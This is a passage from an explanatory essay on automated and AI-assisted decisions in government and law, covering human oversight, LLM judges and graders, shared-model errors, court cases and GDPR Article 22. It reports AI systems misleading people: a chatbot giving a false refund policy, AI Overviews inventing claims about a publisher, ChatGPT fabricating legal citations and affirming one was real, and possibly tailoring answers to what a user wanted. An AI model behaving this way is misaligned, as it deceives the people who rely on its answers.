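Few organisations make such measurements, and many governments simply require a person to oversee the algorithm. Ben Green criticised this approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make a faulty tool easier to defend without fixing it. An agency can answer doubts about the tool by pointing to the person overseeing it, and can blame that person if something goes wrong. Green concludes that a rule meant to protect people can legitimise tools that an agency should never have adopted.

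The experiments support the first part of this argument, with some qualifications. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly concludes from the European Commission's study that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. But "unable" is too strong as a general description, because reviewers with relevant knowledge do improve on a weaker machine, and the trial with the coloured lights suggests that better-designed review can help.

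None of these experiments tests the second part, whether oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse tools, because that depends on how governments behave. When asked about flawed summaries, the Home Office replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence, which at least fits the pattern Green describes.

A defender of oversight rules could reply that agencies will buy these tools anyway, and that an applicant is better off with an imperfect reviewer than with none. That is true if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces, and she also gives the applicant someone to ask for reasons, a benefit the formula leaves out. Green would instead require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the tool. Under that rule, the council would have had to find out how many errors an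 official can catch in seven minutes before offering her signature as a safeguard.

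## When is it right to let a machine judge?

If an agency had to justify its algorithm, as Green proposes, it would probably start with the record of the people it wants to replace. TRAC, a non-profit project that publishes US government data, reports in *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) that one immigration judge in San Francisco granted asylum in 4.8% of cases and another in 97.1% over the six years to August 2025. In New York the rates ran from 2.6% to 92.4%.

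The immigration courts say they assign cases within each court at random. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) points out that if they do, judges with enough cases should get a similar mix of strong and weak claims, so gaps this large must come from something else, such as the judges' own leanings. TRAC concludes that luck alone has decided the fate of countless asylum seekers. Two typical colleagues differ by less, because these figures are extremes among dozens of judges and some judges have specialised caseloads.

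A judge's decisions can also change over time. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout the fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three quarters of them refused a larger share at the end than at the start, by an average of 33 percentage points. Policy and the mix of cases changed too, but an applicant's chances clearly depend on both which judge hears her case and when.

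People can also be prejudiced when they make decisions. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites a large study in which US employers were 2.1% less likely to call back Black applicants than white ones. People are also slow, which does harm. Applicants at the fictional Penbrook council used to wait three weeks for an answer and now wait four days.

### How LLMs compare with judges and examiners

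In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that two other researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. A passenger suffers severe injuries in a car accident, and the judge must decide which state's law applies. Kansas law caps her damages for pain and similar harms at $250,000, while Nebraska law gives her the full $750,000. The accident happened in one of these states, and she and the driver lived in the other.

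Some judges had to follow Wyoming's rule, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to follow South Dakota's looser standard, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The original researchers took this to mean the state where both people lived. The judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time, about as often as they would have by chance. GPT-5 chose it in all 200 runs.

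The judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks, and what counts as a mistake is debatable. They applied the cap in 31% of cases, while the researchers read the law as calling for it in 46%. Some judges may have wanted to compensate a disfigured woman in full. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard forbids this, and they take seriously the view that such departures help the law develop. But some judges also avoided the cap under Wyoming's clear rule.

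Most of the judges wrote reasonable opinions, and most opinions didn't mention what the cap would cost the victim. If the cap influenced these judges, they left it out of their written reasons, just as an LLM's explanation can leave out a hint that changed its answer.

*Judge AI* (2026), an earlier study by the same two researchers, tested GPT-4o on a war crimes appeal. The model agreed with human judges most of the time. They differed most when precedent called for upholding the conviction of a sympathetic defendant. The model always upheld the conviction, and the judges were more lenient.

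The evidence on essay marking is more mixed, partly because human markers agree so little. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five people marked the same physics essays, and the average correlation between their rankings was 0.054, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, 2026) compared LLMs with three trained examiners on 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Agreement was 0.77 among the three LLMs in the main comparison and 0.36 among the examiners, where 1 is perfect agreement. The examiners split over five answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive statute, a case the marking rules didn't cover. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points and the third gave 1 or 2. The LLMs converged on the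 majority's reading. The examiners' disagreement had exposed a gap in the rules that somebody needed to fill, so the LLMs' higher agreement isn't necessarily an improvement.

LLMs from different companies can disagree much more than this. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 2,377 essays. On the 1,000-point scale of Brazil's national exam, the strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart, and the models' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as that of trained human markers. If a school uses one model for everyone, a pupil's mark no longer depends on which marker they get, but it does depend on which model the school bought. It may also depend on how staff worded the instructions. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) cites a review of 49 studies in which reliability varied with the model, the instructions and the marking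 scheme.

These systems are improving fast. In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-4.1 followed the law in 50% of runs, slightly less often than the judges, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed it in every run. Developers have released stronger models since. An objection that rests only on today's errors may therefore be out of date by the time an organisation finishes writing its policy. Solove and Matsumi (2024), for example, object that automated decisions rely too much on easily quantified data. This is a good criticism of a scoring program that counts rare words, but an LLM can read the applicant's whole letter.

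### If the machine were more accurate

Suppose a program made fewer mistakes than the council's official, for every group of applicants. The legal theorist Vincent Chiao argues that a program should be compared with what people actually do, not with an ideal that no court has reached. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter replying to him, accepts that a small improvement is worth having, but says that nobody can recognise an improvement without some idea of what a good decision would be.

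Accuracy is very hard to measure in asylum cases because nobody has a list of which applicants deserved protection. The grant rates in San Francisco prove that the judges are inconsistent, but not which of them is right. A program could treat like cases alike and still refuse far too many people. It is easiest to prove that a machine is more accurate than a person where people already agree on the answers, but people rarely fight over those decisions.

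Sometimes, though, the evidence will be good enough. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) finds no general justification for a right to insist on a human even then. Huq instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", and would limit machines to decisions that come in large numbers and have enough past data to learn from. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises his reasoning that there is no reason to prefer a person's errors to a machine's unless the machine's are harder to put right. Three objections would still apply even if the machine were more accurate.

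### Reasons from someone who can be questioned

A council owes a housing applicant reasons from someone she can question. A program can produce reasons, but nobody can hold it to account for them.

Defenders of delegation can reply that the reasons people give are often no better than a machine's. Posner and Saran found GPT-5's opinions clear and accurate in every case, and they were able to change one fact and rerun the case, which nobody can do with a judge who has already heard it. But a rerun only shows which facts affected the decision, and somebody still has to judge whether those facts should have mattered.

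This objection is a reason to have a person answer for each decision, but not to have a person make each one. The head of housing could answer for a program's refusals if she could investigate a case and change the result. A hearing before the decision has a further advantage, because an applicant who sees that the official has misunderstood her can correct him. But an LLM could also ask her about an unclear sentence, so this advantage may not last.

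Huq's approach would focus on the program as a whole. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* explains that individual appeals can increase errors. If mostly wealthy parents challenge their children's correctly low grades, and tired reviewers give in, the marks become less accurate and less fair. Texas, which never lowers an essay mark on review, runs some of this risk. But even a very good program makes mistakes, and its average accuracy doesn't help an applicant it wrongly refuses. An organisation needs to check the whole program and also have someone who can correct individual mistakes.

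### Bearing the moral weight

The philosopher Christine Susienka makes an argument that would apply even to a machine that was always right. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, is concerned with decisions such as a life sentence or the refusal of a life-saving treatment, where a judge or doctor already has duties to the person concerned. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every human being is entitled to recognition respect, which means that others take her seriously as a moral equal.
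2. When a decision can change someone's life, this respect requires a moral agent to understand what it means for her, endorse it and take responsibility for it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
3. An AI system can reach the right conclusion, but it can't take responsibility or share human vulnerability.
4. So leaving the decision to an AI system denies the person respect, even if the decision is correct.

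A person who merely reads out the system's conclusion doesn't meet the second requirement. Susienka also doubts that the power to override the system would be enough, because psychological and structural pressures to go along with the system make people unlikely to override it often. She adds that the deciders lose something too, because having to impose a harsh sentence herself may lead a judge to ask whether the law is just, and a society that hands over such decisions may no longer ask that question.

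The most obvious reply is that a wrong decision also offends dignity. Someone who spends ten years in prison because of a judge's mistake has hardly been shown more respect than someone whom a program correctly acquitted. If the machine makes far fewer mistakes, insisting on a human judge sends more people to prison wrongly so that everyone can have recognition. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best available option, and that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer it. She wants the public to decide the limits and to admit that something has been lost.

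People may not get much recognition now, either. An official with seven minutes for each file isn't bearing much moral weight. Susienka says a person deserves a judgement about her own case, not a report about people like her, but human judges generalise too. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that simple decision trees using only a few facts could accurately model judges' bail decisions.

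The dignity argument therefore gives an organisation a reason to keep a human judge only if that judge has the time and attention to consider the person being judged. It also covers fewer decisions than its name suggests. A pupil taking a listening test, for example, has no obvious claim to a human marker on grounds of dignity.

### The same mistake in every office

Suppose 1,000 people qualify for help, and each applies to three offices. Each office wrongly refuses 10% of qualified applicants. If the offices make their mistakes independently, all three will refuse the same person in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, which is one person in the 1,000 on average. If they share one model that makes the same mistake whenever it is given the same application, all three can refuse the same 100 people.

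| Offices that wrongly refuse a person | People, with independent deciders | People, with one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 900 |
| One | 243 | 0 |
| Two | 27 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 100 |

Both columns contain 300 wrong refusals. With independent deciders, 271 people are wrongly refused at least once, but nearly all of them get help from another office. With the shared model, only 100 people are wrongly refused, but none of them gets help anywhere. An office that looked only at its own error rate would see no difference.

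Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for this pattern in real decisions about more than three million people who had applied for jobs through pymetrics, a company whose programs score applicants on how they play short online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, the programs rejected 4% for all ten, more than chance would produce. In an earlier study of 108 large US companies, which didn't all rely on one supplier, the number of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what chance would produce.

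The data don't show whether these rejections were mistakes, and they come from games rather than language. But in a simulation, applicants needed to submit 25 applications to reduce their risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

Buying different models helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 LLMs on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

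Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each picked an LLM at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuitable, so not all of these rejections were mistakes.

Bone and colleagues found that further training to turn raw models into assistants made ten small LLMs better at choosing applicants by their qualifications. The training also raised the share of applicants whom every model rejected from 5.6% to 17.3%. This share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because of a bias against older applicants.

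*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the danger of firms sharing a hiring program is exaggerated. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the firms share a program. Sharing may change who those ten are, but it isn't clear that it makes a whole social group more likely to be excluded. It may also make bias easier to find and remove, because there is only one program to examine.

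This is a good reply for jobs and for the council's flats, which are also limited in number. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that it doesn't work when everyone above a fixed threshold succeeds. Asylum and many benefits are like this, since wrongly refusing a refugee doesn't free a place for someone else. A single program would also be easier to misuse. A government that wanted more refusals could change one instruction without persuading or replacing hundreds of judges.

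Shared errors matter most when someone appeals. If the reviewing office uses the same model as the first office, or reads the same summary, it may repeat the first office's error, leaving the applicant without a real second chance.

### Choosing what to delegate

The case for letting a machine judge is strongest when a mistake would do little harm. If a program misroutes a letter about bin collection, nobody needs a moral agent to take responsibility for it. Higher stakes strengthen the dignity argument, but they also increase the harm that a careless or prejudiced official can do, so high stakes alone don't settle whether a machine should judge.

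Whether it is right to let a machine judge depends largely on whether anyone can undo its mistakes. A school can correct a mark before it sends out certificates, but a government can't undo what happens to someone it has deported to a dangerous country. The same program may be suitable for one outcome but not another, which is why Pasquale and Malgieri would allow automated scoring for granting benefits but not for refusing a plausible claim.

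An organisation also has to be able to check the machine's answers. This is possible for a listening test, like the one that Cambridge English's system marked wrongly, because it has an answer key. In such cases a machine's errors are easier to measure than a person's, since someone can run it on 10,000 known examples overnight, and any correction then applies to everybody at once. For an asylum claim or an essay, there may be no agreed answer. Calling the machine more accurate then means only that it agrees with certain people, and the organisation should say which people and why it trusts them.

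Finally, the person affected may have a real alternative. Applicants could choose the program if they distrust human officials, or an official if they want a person to hear them. But if the program answers in four days and the official takes nine months, someone sleeping in her car doesn't have much of a choice.

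## Can an organisation blame the machine in court?

A court can't penalise a program, so when an organisation blames one, the court has to decide whether the program's output counts as the organisation's own act. If it does, the organisation may still be able to argue that it took reasonable care. Judges in the US, Canada and Germany have recently held organisations to what their systems wrote, but an Australian court let the tax office disown a computer-generated letter.

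### ChatGPT and the cancelled humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds research, museums and archives. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million, and grantees and scholarly associations sued. The federal judge McMahon (2026) ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* on 7 May 2026 that the cancellations were unlawful.

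President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated how closely each grant awarded under President Biden was connected to DEI, as high, medium, low or not applicable. Two young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Neither had experience in government or in awarding grants.

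Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from a spreadsheet and asked whether the project related "at all" to DEI. The answer had to start with yes or no and give a reason, in fewer than 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and he admitted he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term. He and Cavanaugh never read the grant applications.

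ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" exhibition, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and the preservation of old Boston Pops concert recordings. It also answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a project for veterans in West Texas. McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred what Fox was looking for and supplied it. That is possible, but the wording of the question alone could explain many of the answers, because "at all" sets a very low threshold and most humanities projects have something to do with a culture or a community.

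Fox copied ChatGPT's answers into his lists of grants to cancel and sent them to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, without telling him where the reasons came from. McDonald replied that a grant should continue if the reason given for cancelling it showed no connection to DEI, but he added that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE staff wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them. About 40 grants from the Biden years survived. McMahon counts 1,057 that the government cancelled solely because this process had linked them to DEI. The government cancelled others simply because they dated from Biden's presidency, even if ChatGPT had not linked them to DEI.

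The US constitution forbids the government from withdrawing this kind of funding because it dislikes a grantee's viewpoint. The government suggested that if grants had been sorted by viewpoint, ChatGPT had done it. McMahon compared this to the excuse used by one of the comedian Flip Wilson's characters, "The devil made me do it." In her view, ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but the government couldn't name one grant that he had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT.

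The excuse was also weak because Fox defended the answers when lawyers questioned him under oath. One of ChatGPT's answers was that a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour was related to DEI. Fox agreed, because the film focused on Jewish culture and women's voices. Once he had considered ChatGPT's reason and endorsed it, it no longer mattered much whether the reason was originally his.

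McMahon doesn't forbid agencies to sort grants with an LLM. One of her three grounds, that Congress had given DOGE no power over these grants, would have applied even if Fox had read every application himself. The other two were discrimination by viewpoint and discrimination by characteristics such as race, religion and sex. The last ground rested partly on a list of search terms Fox had compiled, including "tribal" and "gay". On AI, she adds that when the government adopts a program's classifications as part of an official action, they become its own for constitutional purposes. Under that rule, a supplier's urgency scores would become the fictional council's own once it adopted them, even though it didn't write the scoring program.

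McMahon called McDonald's signature a "fig leaf", because it made the cancellations look like the work of the official with legal authority to make them. In Rubel and colleagues' terms, the government tried to launder its agency through a person as well as through software.

The grantees found out about ChatGPT only because they sued. The letters they had received cited the president's agenda and the agency's priorities. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, and none mentioned AI. After McMahon ordered it to search properly, it produced about 3,700 more, which showed how Fox had used ChatGPT.

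### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known case about a chatbot, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, concerns a much smaller sum. Rivers (2024) decided it at a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot said passengers could apply for the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

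Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot is part of the airline's website, and that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or in a chat.

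That settled whose statement it was, but Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation. This meant showing that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it negligently gave wrong or misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result. Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

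He found the airline negligent on very little evidence, because it didn't explain what kind of chatbot it used or how it had checked the answers. An airline with test records like those of the fictional Penbrook council might have had a real defence, since negligence depends on how much care the company took. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never showed the tribunal. A small-claims ruling against such a poor defence is a weak precedent, although the point about the website seems right.

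Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, and C$812.02 with interest and fees.

### Google's AI Overviews

Google had a stronger argument than Air Canada, because its system summarises what other people have published. In January 2026 someone searched Google for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box had suggested. The AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results, started with "Yes". It associated the publisher and a related company with dubious firms and subscription traps, and included advice for readers. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about a different business, which didn't mention either publisher.

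On 28 May 2026 Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), issued a preliminary injunction against Google over claims in its AI Overviews. The court banned most of the disputed claims but refused to ban two, and it set fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives three reasons why the court denied Google that privilege: the overviews were in Google's own words, they made claims that appeared in none of the sources, and treating the overviews like search results would have left the victims without a remedy.

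Under earlier German rulings, a search engine operator has to act on a harmful result only after somebody has alerted it to an obvious violation, because it can't be expected to check the whole internet and usually has no contact with the people who wrote the pages. The Munich court thought an overview was different because Google can compare its own summary with the pages it draws on, and because people don't need overviews to find their way around the internet when they have ordinary search results.

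Google replied that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users could check, but held that a false statement doesn't become harmless just because a reader could disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to magazine covers, because many people read only the headline. The judges added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to open every link to verify it. That is hard for Google to dispute while it advertises the feature as a way to save time.

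Perhaps the best reason was that the victims had no alternative. The publishers couldn't sue the law firm, because it had never written about them. If Google had to correct only obvious errors, nobody would have to correct a false claim that takes some research to disprove. The court therefore attributed the claim to the company that offers the system and controls its algorithms. Both this court and Rivers found someone to answer for a machine's statement without having to decide, as Löhr would, whether the machine itself could be responsible.

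Unlike Moffatt, the publishers didn't have to show negligence, because German law lets a person stop an unlawful statement even if no one was at fault. They might still have had to show fault to claim damages. The court also considered whether Google's duty to check might begin only with a complaint. It didn't have to decide, because the publishers had complained on 2 February, by email and then through Google's form, and Google had asked them for more information three weeks later. At some point the overview began to warn readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, which showed that the system could distinguish between them.

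The injunction is provisional, and Google was preparing to appeal in June (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

### A letter that wasn't a decision

In an Australian case, it helped the organisation that no human had made the decision. A taxpayer called Pintarich owed the tax office a large sum plus interest. In December 2014 he received a letter saying that a payment of about A$839,000 by the end of January would settle the debt, including the interest. He paid, but the tax office later demanded more interest, saying that nobody had decided to waive it. An official had typed some details into a template, a computer had generated the letter, and the official hadn't read it before it went out.

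In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office by two judges to one. For the majority, a decision normally has two elements:

1. Someone reaches a conclusion through a mental process.
2. An outward act, such as sending a letter, expresses that conclusion.

No official had reached the conclusion stated in the letter Pintarich received, so he had no decision to rely on. Australia's highest court declined to hear his appeal.

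Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to change with technology, because computers now do some or all of the deciding without human mental input. He also worried that the majority's rule would let an agency send a letter that looks like a decision and later announce that nobody meant it. People then couldn't safely act on anything the agency sent them.

Moffatt and Pintarich were asking for different things, which is why Pintarich's result looks like the opposite of Moffatt's. Moffatt needed only a misleading statement, which a company can make without deciding anything. Pintarich needed a valid exercise of a legal power to waive interest, which Parliament had given to particular officials. McMahon's ruling on DOGE's authority uses similar reasoning. In both cases, the person with the legal power hadn't really made the decision, so it had no effect. This protected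 the grantees because the letters took something away from them, but it hurt Pintarich because his letter gave him something.

Kerr's worry therefore seems justified mainly where the agency can choose. If the council's software mistakenly sends the housing applicant an acceptance, the council has a strong reason to argue that no official considered her case, but it has no such reason if the software sends her a refusal. A fairer rule would hold an agency to a letter that someone has reasonably relied on, at least if the agency set up the process that produced it. This would sometimes cost public money, but only the agency could have read the letter before it went out.

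Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a program's decision as an official's. The Migration Act does this for certain decisions by the immigration minister. In 2023 the royal commission into Robodebt, a scheme that had used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients who often didn't owe it, recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The government consulted on one in 2024. From 10 December 2026, a privacy reform will require many organisations to disclose in their privacy policies that they use programs to make or help make significant decisions. Taxpayers will be more likely to know that a computer was involved, but the disclosure won't make a computer-generated letter binding.

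### Lawyers and consultants who sign a machine's text

McMahon thought the government's excuse was absurd, partly because lawyers don't get away with it. Many have filed documents citing court cases that an LLM had invented. When judges caught them, most accepted their punishment, though they could have tried to blame ChatGPT.

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury claim against an airline in New York, made the problem famous. One lawyer researched a filing with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed it without checking the cases it cited, some of which ChatGPT had made up. The first lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real and got the reply that it was. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, and he especially criticised the lawyers for standing by the cases after the court had questioned them.

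Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of rulings that deal with material invented by AI. It had passed 500 entries by November 2025 and has kept growing, which suggests that the threat of a fine hasn't been enough to make people check their filings. Many of the people in it had no lawyer. The database includes only errors that a judge noticed and wrote about, so it can't show what share of filings contain them.

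A lawyer's signature nevertheless gives more assurance than the housing official's. US federal rules treat it as a statement that the lawyer has made reasonable inquiries into the facts and the law. The other side's lawyers have a strong incentive to look up the cases, and anyone with a legal database can find out within minutes that one doesn't exist. Nobody has told the official what her signature certifies, and no opponent is checking her file. If the council wants her signature to give the same assurance, it has to define what she must check and give her enough time to do it, along with language training or a translator.

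Consultants don't sign under such rules, but a client can ask for its money back. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a report costing about A$440,000 on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited publications that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The government department said the recommendations hadn't changed. Even if that's true, readers had relied on the references to judge whether the recommendations were well founded.

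The department had commissioned the report and received it before Rudge did. He found the errors because he knew the field.

### Laws that rule out the excuse

Some legislatures have decided not to leave the matter to judges.

| Law | What it changes | What the claimant or regulator still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's AI law (2024) | A business can't defend a breach of the state's consumer protection laws by arguing that generative AI made the statement or committed the act | That somebody broke one of those laws |
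| California's AB 316 (in force since January 2026) | A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously | The ordinary elements of the claim, such as causation and, in many cases, negligence |
| The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (for products sold from 9 December 2026) | Software, including AI, counts as a product, and its manufacturer pays for harm from a defect without proof of fault | A defect, a kind of harm that the directive covers, and a link between them |

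AB 316 stops a company from arguing that "the AI did it" but leaves the rest of the law as it was. The company can still argue that it took reasonable care, that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was to blame. The gap that Matthias described could reappear if the company argues that the harm was unforeseeable. A court would then have to look at how the company tested the system, which is a better question to argue about because it concerns what people did.

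The EU directive addresses a different problem, that an injured person can rarely see inside the software. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and she has shown that it is likely.

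But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. It doesn't cover a wrong refusal of housing, asylum or a job. The housing applicant could claim only if her two months in the hostel had caused her one of the listed harms, and then only against the program's manufacturer or others in the supply chain. The council, which chose to use the program without a check, wouldn't normally be liable under the directive.

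In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which might have helped people harmed by an organisation's careless use of an AI system. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had led to the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these people still depend on each country's own law.

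### What lawsuits leave undone

All these rulings and laws depend on someone bringing a claim, and a claimant needs to know that something went wrong. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The publishers could see the overview and saved a copy. They needed it because the text soon changed and Google disputed that it had ever appeared. An asylum seeker never sees the Home Office's summary of her interview, so she can't spot an error in it or keep a copy as evidence.

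She also has to be able to afford the case. Moffatt argued without a lawyer before a tribunal that charged C$125, and winning C$650.88 still took 15 months from the first refund application. Suppose a company's chatbot costs 1,000 customers that much each, and one in a hundred wins at a tribunal. The customers together have lost about C$651,000, and the company pays out about C$8,100, including interest and tribunal fees. Any check on the chatbot that costs more than C$8,100 would lose the company money, even if it prevented every error. A fine or a damaged reputation could change that.

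Group claims are the best answer to this, and automation may make them easier. McMahon allowed the individual grantees to sue on behalf of a whole class, so her ruling also protects people who never went to court. The government objected that each grant had to be considered separately. She replied that DOGE had considered none of them separately and had put them all through one process in a matter of days. An organisation that runs everybody's case through the same program would have the same difficulty arguing that every case was different.

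Even people who win completely in court may not recover what they lost or learn why they lost it. McDonald testified that he had no idea why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled similar ones. McMahon's order voids the cancellations but doesn't require the government to pay anything immediately, and grantees may need to bring a separate claim in another court to get the money. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who teaches at Pennsylvania State University, had a $60,000 grant to write a book about a temple theft and the trade in stolen antiquities. By her account, the NEH required her to take a year's leave for it. The ruling came a week after her grant was due to end on 30 April 2026.

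## When does the law require a human decision?

A court ruling usually comes after the harm, so some legislators have tried to regulate how organisations reach decisions. Hardly any of their laws require a person to decide. Most give people certain rights if nobody was really involved in the decision, or if a program strongly influenced the result. Whether the housing applicant would have any of these rights depends on the exact wording of the law.

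### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, comes closest to requiring a human decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can still automate such a decision in three situations:

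- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 is weak because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Four programs did nearly all the work behind the council's refusal, but an official signed it. If the signature counts as human involvement, Article 22 doesn't apply, and the applicant can't use it to demand that a person look at her case, because a person supposedly already has. This gives organisations a reason to put somebody's name on every decision, whether or not that person reads anything.

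Under guidelines European data protection regulators issued in 2018, an organisation can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court wasn't persuaded that the review had been much more than a symbolic act. It expected Uber to show what its reviewers had contributed, which seems fair because the drivers couldn't find out themselves.

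The fictional council would struggle to pass this test with its seven-minute reviews. A more careful official who spent half an hour on the case might well pass, but if they relied on the same mistranslation, the applicant would still be in the hostel.

### Scores that others rely on

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on another way to avoid Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sells these scores to banks and other companies. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details and argued that the lender had made the decision.

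If the court had agreed, she would have had nobody to ask how the score worked, because the lender that made the decision didn't know, and SCHUFA, which did, hadn't made the decision. The court therefore held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case.

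The same reasoning applies to an outside supplier that calculates the council's urgency scores, since the council refuses everyone below 60. It is less clear how far the ruling extends to language tools. A summary isn't a probability, but an official who reads nothing else draws on it at least as strongly as a bank draws on a credit score. A court could extend the principle to summaries, but the housing applicant couldn't count on that.

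In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

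For the housing applicant, such an explanation could be that her score would have been 71 if the file had said that her partner left. That would lead her to the mistranslated verb. But this right to an explanation applies to decisions covered by Article 22, so she might first have to prove that the official's involvement was only symbolic.

Other GDPR rights apply whether a person or a machine made the decision. A person can ask for a copy of the data an organisation holds about her and have inaccurate data corrected, subject to some exceptions. Asking for a copy could let her see the English translation and the summary, if she knows they exist.

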